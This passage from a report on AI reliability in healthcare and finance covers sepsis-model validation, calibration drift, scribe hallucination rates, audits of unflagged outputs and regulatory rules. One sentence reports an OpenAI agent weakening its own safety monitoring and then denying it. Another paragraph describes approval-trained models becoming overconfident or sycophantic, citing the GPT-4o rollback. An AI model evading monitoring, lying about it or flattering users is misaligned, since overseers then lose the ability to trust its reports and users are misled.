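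Epic's second version, released in 2022, uses boosted trees and can be tuned to each hospital's past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits and stays at four health systems that had tuned the model and were using it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, where it ran without showing staff its scores.

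| Model and site | Alert threshold | Sepsis cases caught | Share of alerted patients with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Michigan, 2018–19 | 6 | 33% | 12% | 0.63 |
| Version 2, Michigan | 14 | 60% | 13% | 0.82 |
| Version 2, Oregon | 29 | 60% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Version 2, Emory (Georgia) | 37 | 60% | 25% | 0.90 |
| Version 2, MetroHealth (Ohio) | 35 | 60% | 20% | 0.92 |
| Version 2, Tufts (Boston area) | 25 | 62% | 14.5% | 0.86 |

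The first row uses a different definition of sepsis from the others, but the second version is clearly better. On the same visits at the four health systems, the original model's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84. This time, Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 fell within the range that outside researchers found.

The thresholds varied much more than the AUROCs. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases than it expected. The score runs from 0 to 100 but isn't a probability, so a hospital can't work out a sensible threshold without data on its own patients' outcomes.

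The table also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour with no blood count available, because the second version is unreliable in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would reduce the share caught there from 60% to about 42%.

#### Judging each alert

All the figures in the table are per patient, but a nurse has to respond to each alert. Tuttle and colleagues show how much this difference matters. Their per-patient analysis used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. Nobody at the bedside could choose scores this way without knowing when sepsis will start.

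The researchers therefore also went through each stay hour by hour, asking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and only 4% of alerts were right, or 24 false alerts for each true one. They then muted alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to spare staff repeated alerts, and the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alarms muted later, useful alerts.

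When judging individual predictions, Wong, Currey and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Local tuning may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission, so the model's AUROC did not rise just because it gave higher scores early in a stay, when most sepsis begins.

### How hospitals notice drift

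Staff quickly noticed a change in how often the original sepsis model sent alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before to 21% three weeks after, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations and were left with sicker patients on average. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though there were 35% fewer patients. Nurses at Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. The study didn't measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been false alarms or correct warnings about very ill patients.

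Staff noticed because the threshold was fixed, so the number of alerts could rise. By contrast, the US Veterans Health Administration uses a score called CAN to estimate each patient's chance of being admitted to hospital or dying within 90 days, and counts the top 10% as high risk. The high-risk group therefore stays the same size however poorly the score predicts outcomes. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores of over five million veterans a year and compared them with outcomes.

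| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Patients who were admitted or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Patients in the high-risk group | 10% | 10% |
| Share of that group who were admitted or died | 18.3% | 14.3% |

The average prediction was almost exactly right in 2016 and about a quarter too high in 2020. Most of the change came with the pandemic, and Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. The score's ability to pick out the right patients hardly changed. Even if it had caught the same share of true cases and raised false alarms at the same rate as in 2016, the share in the last row would have fallen to 14.9% because fewer veterans were admitted or died.

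Calibration can also drift gradually. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) describes this drift in EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, using a study of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the death rate had fallen to 2.8% but the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, nearly three times as high.

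The same paper describes several models of kidney injury that researchers fitted to veterans' records from 2003 and followed until 2012. Their AUROCs stayed around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the condition became less common, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would not have detected the problem.

In each of these long studies, researchers discovered the drift afterwards by comparing old predictions with recorded outcomes. Hospitals record deaths and admissions anyway, so this comparison takes fairly little extra work. They don't keep a similar record of which sentences in a clinical note were false.

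### Language models in clinics

Reported hallucination rates for clinical language models range from under 2% to nearly 50%, largely because studies count different things. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an experiment in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from generated notes and judged 1.47% to be hallucinated. In a hospital pilot, doctors found hallucinations in 11.5% of notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of staff who answered a survey said they had seen hallucinations.

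All three figures could describe the same tool. If 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated and the errors are independent, 11% of eight-sentence notes will contain a hallucination. After 20 such notes, about nine in ten doctors will have seen one. So a survey of staff mostly measures how long they have used the tool and how carefully they read.

The 11.5% figure comes from one of the more informative studies, a pilot at the University of California, Davis. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) followed 31 doctors there who used an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The doctors used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts it wrote for them.

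| Problem in the draft | Share of 356 notes |
|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% |
| Something said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% |
| Any error posing a serious risk if left uncorrected | 5.3% |

The serious errors included a wrong drug dose and a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who didn't have it. Only 19 notes had serious errors, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. At 5.3%, roughly 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained a serious error.

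It is unknown how many of these errors stayed in the record. The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes, and doctors had left 15% of them unchanged. An unchanged note may have been perfect, or the doctor may not have read it. Matching the editing data with the error ratings could help distinguish these cases, but the study doesn't do this. The average share of words changed ranged from 2% to 69% across doctors.

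A larger evaluation, with independent reviewers, covered a tool built by Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. The tool sends a patient's record to GPT-4o and returns advice on diagnosis and treatment. Clinicians used it in 36,670 consultations at 16 clinics between July and September 2024. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations. They found hallucinations in 3.4% and potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8%, so most of the potentially harmful advice was probably not hallucinated. The most common problem was an unsuitable drug, followed by failure to mention a critical alternative diagnosis.

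The clinicians' own notes had more problems. Reviewers had safety concerns about 37% of the notes as they stood before the clinician consulted the tool, and judged that the tool's advice had removed or reduced a risk in 8% of consultations. The tool's error rate alone therefore doesn't show whether patients are better off with it.

The review *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (2026) describes smaller studies of other uses. In one, AI reduced the median time to write a discharge summary at a rehabilitation service from 23 to 10 minutes, but 9 of the 11 summaries sampled for safety contained at least one error that a therapist had to check. In another, a language model extracted data from patient records for quality reports and agreed with human reviewers 90% of the time. The reviewers were wrong in four of the ten disagreements, so the model's accuracy would be about 94% if both were right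 whenever they agreed.

### Errors outside the review queue

These error rates don't show how many errors a confidence flag would have caught. Measuring that requires checking both flagged and unflagged outputs, which published studies of deployed systems rarely do.

The reason is that finding missed errors means checking unflagged outputs, which takes up the time the flag was supposed to save. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs with a 5% error rate, reviewers would see 1,300 flagged outputs and find 350 errors. Their log would look the same whether the other 8,700 outputs contained 15 errors or 1,500. A fairly small sample would help, though. If 1.7% of the unflagged outputs were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain about five errors.

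*Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* used the right design in a different setting. A language model checked entries in a database of cancer gene variants against published papers, and people reviewed random samples of both flagged and unflagged entries. For financial documents, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes measuring how often reviewers accept a machine's errors and how often they change outputs that were right, but it is a theoretical paper and reports no measurements of either.

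Penda's newer tool shows where such checks would be useful. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that the tool gives a green, yellow or red signal, and that a clinician must review a red one before continuing. The model flags possible problems in the clinician's work rather than its own, but someone still has to review the green cases to count the problems it misses.

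The doctor who held the consultation usually checks the AI scribe's note. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* had providers audit random notes of their own, and explains that independent validation is difficult because the underlying models are proprietary and differ between products. A doctor who misses an error when signing a note may well miss it again when rating it. The model's account of its own work is no substitute, because OpenAI described an agent that weakened internal safety monitoring and then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

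### How people respond to confidence and flags

A confidence score is useful only if it changes what people do, but most chatbot users never see one and have to judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information is lost this way. In its first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The model's own confidence score was token confidence for the multiple-choice questions and Kadavath and colleagues' self-check for trivia.

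| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's score | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than chance, and on the multiple-choice questions they were also strongly overconfident in the models. (The researchers had picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, which probably made the models' scores look more useful than they would be on an ordinary mix.)

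In a second set of experiments with 179 people, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". They trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

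Even so, the better wording did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They seldom knew enough to improve on the model's answers. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. A good flag can help a reader recognize a doubtful answer, but correcting it still takes someone who knows the right one. The participants were lay people and the models are old, so doctors working in their own field might do better.

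In the Kenyan study, reviewers judged that clinicians had fully adopted 25 of the 115 harmful recommendations and partly adopted another 42, or 58% altogether. The clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of consultations, so they weren't accepting everything, but they don't seem to have been good at rejecting the harmful advice in particular. However, the reviewers inferred adoption from the written record, and some of the advice may have repeated what the clinician already planned to do. Follow-up reviews found no patients who had come to harm.

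Frequent false alarms cause the opposite problem, in which staff respond to fewer alerts. With 24 false sepsis alerts for each true one, a nurse who dismissed every alert would be right 96% of the time. *From model failure to system harm* cites research in which staff accepted fewer alerts as notifications repeated, and another study in which doctors' responses to a computer's prompts declined over a series of colonoscopies. Having other staff screen the alerts can spare doctors, but it shifts the work to those staff. The number of errors a flag catches therefore depends on how often it is wrong, even if the model's ranking ability stays the same.

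### When the alerts change the outcomes

We can see most of these effects only by observing a system in use, but using the system also changes the data we judge it by. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, so it can look correct whether or not the patient has sepsis. A correct alert can also look false if it leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis.

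Suppose a model alerts on 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without the alerts. If early treatment prevents 10 of these cases, the records will contain 20 sepsis cases. If the alerts also cause staff to take cultures and give antibiotics to 15 patients whose organs are failing for another reason, the records will contain 35. The recorded outcomes alone aren't enough to tell which of these effects the alerts had.

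This may also have favoured the second version of the sepsis model over the first, because only the second triggered alerts during the comparison. Wong, Currey and colleagues give two reasons to think the bias was small. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change when the new version arrived, and all four health systems had already used alerts from the old one. The silent test at Tufts also offers some support, because the AUROC was still 0.86 per patient when staff never saw the scores. Silent tests avoid the problem, but they can't show how staff would respond or whether alerts save lives. The study of the four health systems didn't measure the effect on deaths either.

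The studies of language models have different weaknesses. The Davis doctors were volunteers, most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, and they judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. The Kenyan reviewers were independent but had only the written record, so they might not have known about things the clinician saw or did but didn't write down.

Evaluations also take longer to appear than new versions of the tools. Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, but the study of the four health systems did not appear until 2026, when more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. Penda introduced a new version of its tool in January 2025, 14 months before the safety evaluation of the old one was published.

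## Which feedback and governance measures improve reliability

Published evaluations often describe a version of a tool that its users have already replaced, so an organisation that relies on a confidence threshold has to keep checking its own system. The best-supported method is to compare confidence scores with outcomes, then refit the scores and the threshold. Official rules mostly require less specific measures, such as monitoring or human oversight, and there is little evidence on whether following them reduces errors.

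### The feedback loop

The loop has five steps:

1. Collect outcomes. For a sample of outputs, record the confidence score, the version of the model and prompt, and whether the output was right.
2. Compare the scores with the outcomes. If 80% of the outputs that scored 0.90 were right, the score is ten points too high at that level.
3. Recalibrate by fitting a function that corrects the scores.
4. Reset the threshold, using labelled cases that played no part in step 3, so that the error rate among the outputs that pass stays within the limit.
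5. Repeat with new cases, and sooner if the model, the prompt or the kind of case changes.

For a structured model, the first step, finding out whether its predictions were right, mostly happens in the course of ordinary business. Suppose a bank's model predicts a 4% risk of default for each of 5,000 borrowers, and 300 of them (6%) default. The bank already knows who stopped paying, so it can correct the 4% to 6% with no extra work. If it lends only to people with a risk below 5%, it should now refuse applicants like these. The main drawback is that a one-year default risk takes a year to check, and the economy may have changed by then.

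For generated text, somebody has to produce the outcomes by grading the text. If checking a summary against the patient's notes takes ten minutes, grading 300 summaries takes 50 hours, and a second grader doubles that. A second grader is often necessary, because the clinicians who judged GPT-4o's summaries of discharge letters frequently disagreed. The hospital has to repeat the grading each time it repeats the feedback loop.

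### Auditing the outputs that nobody reviewed

The feedback loop needs labels from a random sample of unflagged outputs as well as from the flagged outputs that reviewers already label. As explained earlier, this sample is needed to measure the errors that pass the threshold. Outputs that users complained about can't replace it, because people complain only about errors they notice.

Suppose reviewers grade 300 random unflagged outputs and find six errors. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 4.3%. If the hospital tolerates 3%, this sample is too small to show whether the system is within the limit. At the same 2% error rate, reviewers would need to grade about 1,120 outputs to bring the top of the interval below 3%, which would take nearly 190 hours at ten minutes each. The hospital can spread that work over a year, provided the system doesn't change during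 that time.

Skipping the audit also corrupts the next round of the loop. Take the earlier example of 10,000 outputs with 500 errors, and suppose the scores divide them like this:

| Score | Outputs | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or higher | 6,000 | 60 |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 2,700 | 90 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 700 | 100 |
| Below 0.70 | 600 | 250 |

With a threshold of 0.80, 8,700 outputs skip review and 150 of them are wrong, an error rate of 1.7%, which is within the hospital's 2% limit. If the hospital records every unreviewed output as correct, it sees no errors among these outputs, and the threshold looks needlessly strict. Lowering it to 0.70 would let 9,400 outputs through. From its records, the hospital would expect 100 errors among them, or 1.1%, but there would be 250, or 2.7%. Nobody would then review the outputs between 0.70 and 0.79 either, so their errors would also go unrecorded and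 the threshold would look too strict again.

Leaving the unreviewed outputs out of the data avoids that mistake, but the recalibration function then has to extrapolate from low scores to high ones. If there were a cluster of confident errors above the threshold, the data would not include it.

A random audit corrects both problems. If the hospital grades 300 of the 8,700 unflagged outputs, each audited output represents 29, so it should be counted 29 times in the recalibration, while each flagged output is counted once. Five errors in the audit would then give an estimate of 145 errors, close to the true 150. The estimate is rough, since five errors in 300 are consistent with about 60 to 330 errors among the 8,700, but it is not biased toward making the system look safe.

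Structured models have the same problem when their predictions determine which outcomes get recorded. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In the Taiwan study of worker fatigue, Wang and Chen put 58% of the 314 workers in the lowest-priority group, and 9.3% of that group were fatigued. That is about 17 of the 78 fatigued workers, and the researchers could count them only because every worker had filled in the fatigue questionnaire. If the company later gave the questionnaire only to workers the model had flagged, its data would omit those 17. Wang and Chen describe their thresholds as provisional, partly because they chose and tested them on the same predictions, and they want them recalibrated locally before use.

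### Scheduled recalibration

The strongest argument for regular recalibration is how large errors can grow without it. By the end of the heart surgery study described earlier, EuroSCORE predicted an average death risk of 7.6%, but 2.8% of patients died. Dividing every patient's odds by about 2.9 would have removed most of that gap, lowering a stated risk of 10% to about 4%.

However, the long drift studies measured the damage and did not test a recalibration schedule. Recalibrating on a schedule can also do harm when there are few outcomes. If the true risk stays at 3% and a clinic recalibrates each year on 200 patients, it will usually see between 2 and 11 events. It could set the model's average predicted risk anywhere from 1% to 5.5%, even though the true risk had not changed. In such cases, pooling several years of data or correcting only the average prediction is safer.

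The evidence is better for resetting thresholds locally than for retraining the whole model locally. The thresholds for Epic's second sepsis model varied so much between hospitals that one borrowed from another hospital could have failed badly. The benefit of local retraining is less clear. In the Boston area, the version that wasn't retrained had an AUROC within the range of the four retrained versions, but the hospitals differed in too many ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

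Recalibration can't fix a model that ranks cases no better than chance. The chronic kidney disease prediction models whose AUROC fell to near 0.5 on a new database would have given nearly everyone the same risk after recalibration.

### Drift alarms

A drift alarm makes the loop's comparison of scores and outcomes a routine test. For example, a hospital might grade 300 random unflagged outputs each month, expect six (2%) to be wrong, and raise an alarm if it finds 13 or more errors.

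| True error rate | Chance of an alarm in one month | Chance over a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, as expected | 0.8% | 9% in a year |
| 4% | 42% | 81% within three months |

The alarm will therefore probably miss a doubling of the error rate in the first month and will take a few months to detect it reliably. Lowering the limit to 11 errors would catch the change sooner but would raise the chance of at least one false alarm in a year to about 40%. The choice of limit depends on whether late detection or a false alarm would be worse.

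Alarms that don't need labels are faster but detect less. The monitor for tabular foundation models and the check on how often each option appears, both described earlier, detected certain changes well in experiments, but neither can detect a change that affects only the correct answers. In practice, the best-documented alarm was informal complaints from nurses at Michigan about the number of sepsis alerts. That case shows people can respond quickly to a visible change, but it doesn't show that pausing the alerts was right.

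### Testing again after an update

When a language model is updated, its scores need to be retested as well as its answers. Suppose the old and new versions each get 15 of 300 test cases wrong, but the old version scores ten of its wrong answers below the threshold and the new version only four. The number of errors that get through rises from 5 to 11, but a test of accuracy alone would show no change.

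The earlier Qwen3-4B experiment gives direct evidence that re-testing and refitting can work. After a new prompt made the model's threshold fail, refitting the threshold brought the error rate back within the limit but greatly reduced coverage. Another prompt hardly changed the error rate, so refitting after every small edit would often be unnecessary. Running a fixed set of labelled cases first shows which changes require refitting.

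### Grading by a second model

A second language model can grade far more outputs than people can, which makes it attractive for audits. But its own mistakes matter most when errors are rare. Suppose the grader catches a share *s* of the wrong outputs and wrongly rejects a share *f* of the right ones. If it rejects a share *a* of all outputs, the true error rate is

$$e = \frac{a - f}{s - f}$$

With *s* = 80%, *f* = 5% and a true error rate of 2%, the grader rejects 6.5% of outputs, more than three times the true error rate. The formula recovers the 2% exactly if the hospital knows *s* and *f*, but if the hospital believes *f* is 4%, the estimate rises to 3.3%. Measuring *f* to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 outputs that people have confirmed are correct, more than the 1,120 gradings needed to audit the system without the second model.

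A second model is therefore a poor replacement for a human audit of a fairly accurate system. It is more useful for sorting outputs, with people checking what it rejects and a random sample of what it accepts. The two automated judges at Augnito gave very different hallucination rates for the same notes, so comparing such judges with people is essential. The more lenient judge's total was close to the human annotators', but it may have rejected different notes.

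Graders built from ordinary software need the same check. Sánchez learned from an audit how much the office-work results depended on the grading program. The audit included people who graded without seeing the program's verdicts.

### Linking claims to their sources

Some systems attach a source to each claim so that the reader can check it. Sánchez calls this link a receipt and argues that people who sign documents need receipts more than confidence scores, because they can check a source before signing. In the test, each model had to list the files its answer relied on and state its confidence. The study did not test whether receipts reduce errors, which Sánchez leaves for later work.

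A link to the source should make an invented fact easier to expose, because the source won't contain it, but it should help less when the mistake lies in how the model combined its sources. Sánchez gives the example of a credit analyst who must decide whether a fund may add to a position. The analyst needs the version of the fund's mandate in force that day, the relevant clause and the fund's current value, which are in three documents that don't refer to one another. An answer based on an old version of the mandate could cite a real document accurately and still be wrong. On the questions that needed five linked look-ups, the six models were right between 38% and 71% of the time when they had to search the full folder.

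Receipts could also improve feedback by showing why an answer was marked wrong. The label "wrong" doesn't show whether the model failed to find a document, misread it, or gave the right answer in a format the grader rejected. These problems need different fixes, and recalibration doesn't fix any of them.

### Corrections and approval from users

Users' corrections are easy to collect as labels but hard to interpret. As in the Davis pilot, an unchanged draft may be correct or unread. A doctor may also rewrite a correct sentence for style. Corrections are most useful when the user marks an error and gives its type, as the Davis doctors did for the drafts they rated.

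Counting acceptance as proof of correctness is worse. The Kenyan clinicians at least partly adopted over half of the recommendations that reviewers identified as harmful. If the developers had used adoption as a label, those recommendations would have been labeled as good advice in the next training set.

Training a model on users' approval can also make it sound too confident. Suppose users approve of 90% of right answers when the wording is confident and 75% when it is hesitant, and that the figures for wrong answers are 60% and 50%. Confident wording gets more approval in both cases, so a model trained to maximise approval will stop expressing doubt, however likely it is to be wrong. In the trust experiments described earlier, people trusted hesitant answers less, which supports part of this argument.

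In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable. The company later wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed the changes had weakened the signal that kept this tendency in check. Excessive agreeableness differs from overconfidence, but both win the model approval without making it more accurate. Developers can avoid this problem by using ratings to choose which outputs experts should check, and training only on the experts' labels.

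### What official rules require

#### US banks

SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, was the main US text on this subject for 15 years. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also removed the 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

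The new guidance describes most of the feedback loop. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, monitoring the model as customers and markets change, and considering recalibration when errors exceed the bank's own limits. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, even if the code is secret. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism of the model, rather than of each output, by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get the model changed.

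The guidance is not compulsory and is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also gives no figure for acceptable error. This follows a wider policy at one of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which intends to limit numerical thresholds in its guidance, according to the regulations reprinted by CustomsMobile.

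A footnote in the regulators' model risk guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the guidance, a bank should use its own risk management to decide how to control them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that this leaves bankers to sort out the hardest cases themselves. In November 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, which uses the US government's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence". The framework creates no requirements, but it suggests monitoring both average performance and rare failures that could cause serious harm, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It also distinguishes between reviewing each output before use and monitoring the system with the power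 to intervene.

The framework ranks risks sensibly. For example, the OCC (2026) says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, a bank should audit more of the unflagged outputs that trigger payments than of those an employee will rewrite anyway.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's summary, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties depend on how a system is used, not on whether it is structured or generative.

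The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article sets a fixed amount of review only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

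Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and providers must declare that level and how they measured it, but it does not require calibration. The providers of Models A and B from the first section could both truthfully declare an accuracy of 90%, although one model is useless for flagging errors and the other is perfect at it. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats the meaning of appropriate accuracy as an open question, made harder by the wide range of systems the Act covers.

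According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, developers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Recalibrating only on flagged outputs seems close to the kind of feedback loop this rule is meant to address. Because the rule is limited to systems that keep learning, it is less clear whether it would apply to a hospital that adjusts a threshold by hand.

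Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's lifetime. It comes closest to requiring the first two steps of the loop, but it does not require a random audit of unflagged outputs. The European Commission's *Article 72* sets a deadline of 2 September 2027 for guidance and a template for the plans, only three months before the first high-risk duties apply. The detailed technical standards are also late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

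#### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a scheme that suits recalibration unusually well. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes to an AI device when it first applies for authorisation. The plan describes the changes and how the manufacturer will assess them, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan exactly (Ballard Spahr, 2025).

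A plan could, for example, allow yearly recalibration of a sepsis predictor on a hospital's latest outcomes, as long as the new version passes a fixed test. The scheme removes a reason to leave an outdated model in place, but it doesn't require anyone to recalibrate, and the guidance is not legally binding. The scheme suits generative models less well because a device maker can't easily describe in advance a change that another company will make to the underlying language model.

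In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on testing generative devices before release and monitoring them afterwards. In October, US and UK regulators were still describing their frameworks as work in progress, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

Authorisation is weak evidence that a device helps patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) linked only 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Three were evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. This search may have missed unregistered studies, and it doesn't show that the other devices are ineffective.

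#### NIST and Illinois

The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) and a companion profile for generative AI (2024). The documents recommend monitoring systems in use, defining who oversees them and checking the sources that a generative model cites. They don't set a threshold or a required level of calibration.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law concerns the safety of the most powerful models and doesn't cover how a hospital should check the confidence scores of a summary tool.

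| Text | Calibration | Threshold for flagging | Monitoring | Human review | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance | Suggested when errors exceed the bank's limits | None set | Recommended | Experts review the model | Not binding; excludes generative AI |
| OCC examiner framework | Not required | None set | Suggested | Suggested, depending on the risk | Not binding |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 15 and 72 | Not required | None set | Required | The system must allow it | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
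| FDA change plans | If the plan includes it | If the plan includes it | If the plan includes it | If the plan includes it | Optional, but makers must follow an authorised plan |
| NIST framework | Not required | None set | Recommended | Recommended | Voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not required | None set | Annual outside audits of developers | Not required for each output | Binding; audits start in 2028 |

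There is no direct evidence that these rules reduce errors. The bank regulators drew on supervisory experience and industry comments, which are informative but don't show how many errors the old guidance prevented. The EU duties and the Illinois audits have not begun. Measuring their effect would require error rates from before and after they begin, so organisations would have to start random audits now.

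### Is human review enough?

Many of these texts rely on people to catch the model's errors. A reviewer who reads every output doesn't need a confidence score, a threshold or recalibration, and can catch confident errors that a flag would miss. In the example with 500 errors among 10,000 outputs, the flag sends 1,300 outputs to reviewers, including 350 of the errors. The table shows how many errors remain.

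| Share of errors that reviewers catch in what they read | Errors left if they read everything | Errors left if they read only flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 185 |
| 60% | 200 | 290 |
| 40% | 300 | 360 |

If reviewers are equally careful, reading everything leaves fewer errors than reading only what is flagged, but using the flag removes 87% of the reading. Human review also adds information the model lacks, such as what the patient said in the corridor, and leaves a person responsible for the decision.

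However, reviewers are probably less careful when they read everything, because they are likely to skim when most of the thousands of outputs are correct. If they catch 90% of the errors in a short flagged queue but only 60% when they read everything, 185 errors remain with flagging and 200 without it, and flagging requires an eighth of the reading. The Kenyan clinicians' adoption of harmful advice also suggests that people miss many errors. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one commentator warns that too many people treat oversight as a cure-all, and that people don't always judge a model's decisions well, partly because they often can't tell how it reached them.

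Article 14 takes a modest approach to automation bias. As Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe it, providers must enable overseers to be aware of the bias. A doctor who knows about the bias can still approve a wrong dose at the end of a long shift. The Act also doesn't treat oversight as sufficient on its own. The passage quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) presents oversight as protection particularly against risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and risk management, have been applied.

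Whether human review is enough depends mainly on the share of errors that reviewers catch. An organisation can measure this by planting known errors in the review queue, counting how many the reviewers find, and removing the rest before anyone acts on them. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 60%, with a 95% interval of 46% to 72%. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, including omissions and plausible wrong doses, because a test made up of obvious mistakes would overstate the catch rate.
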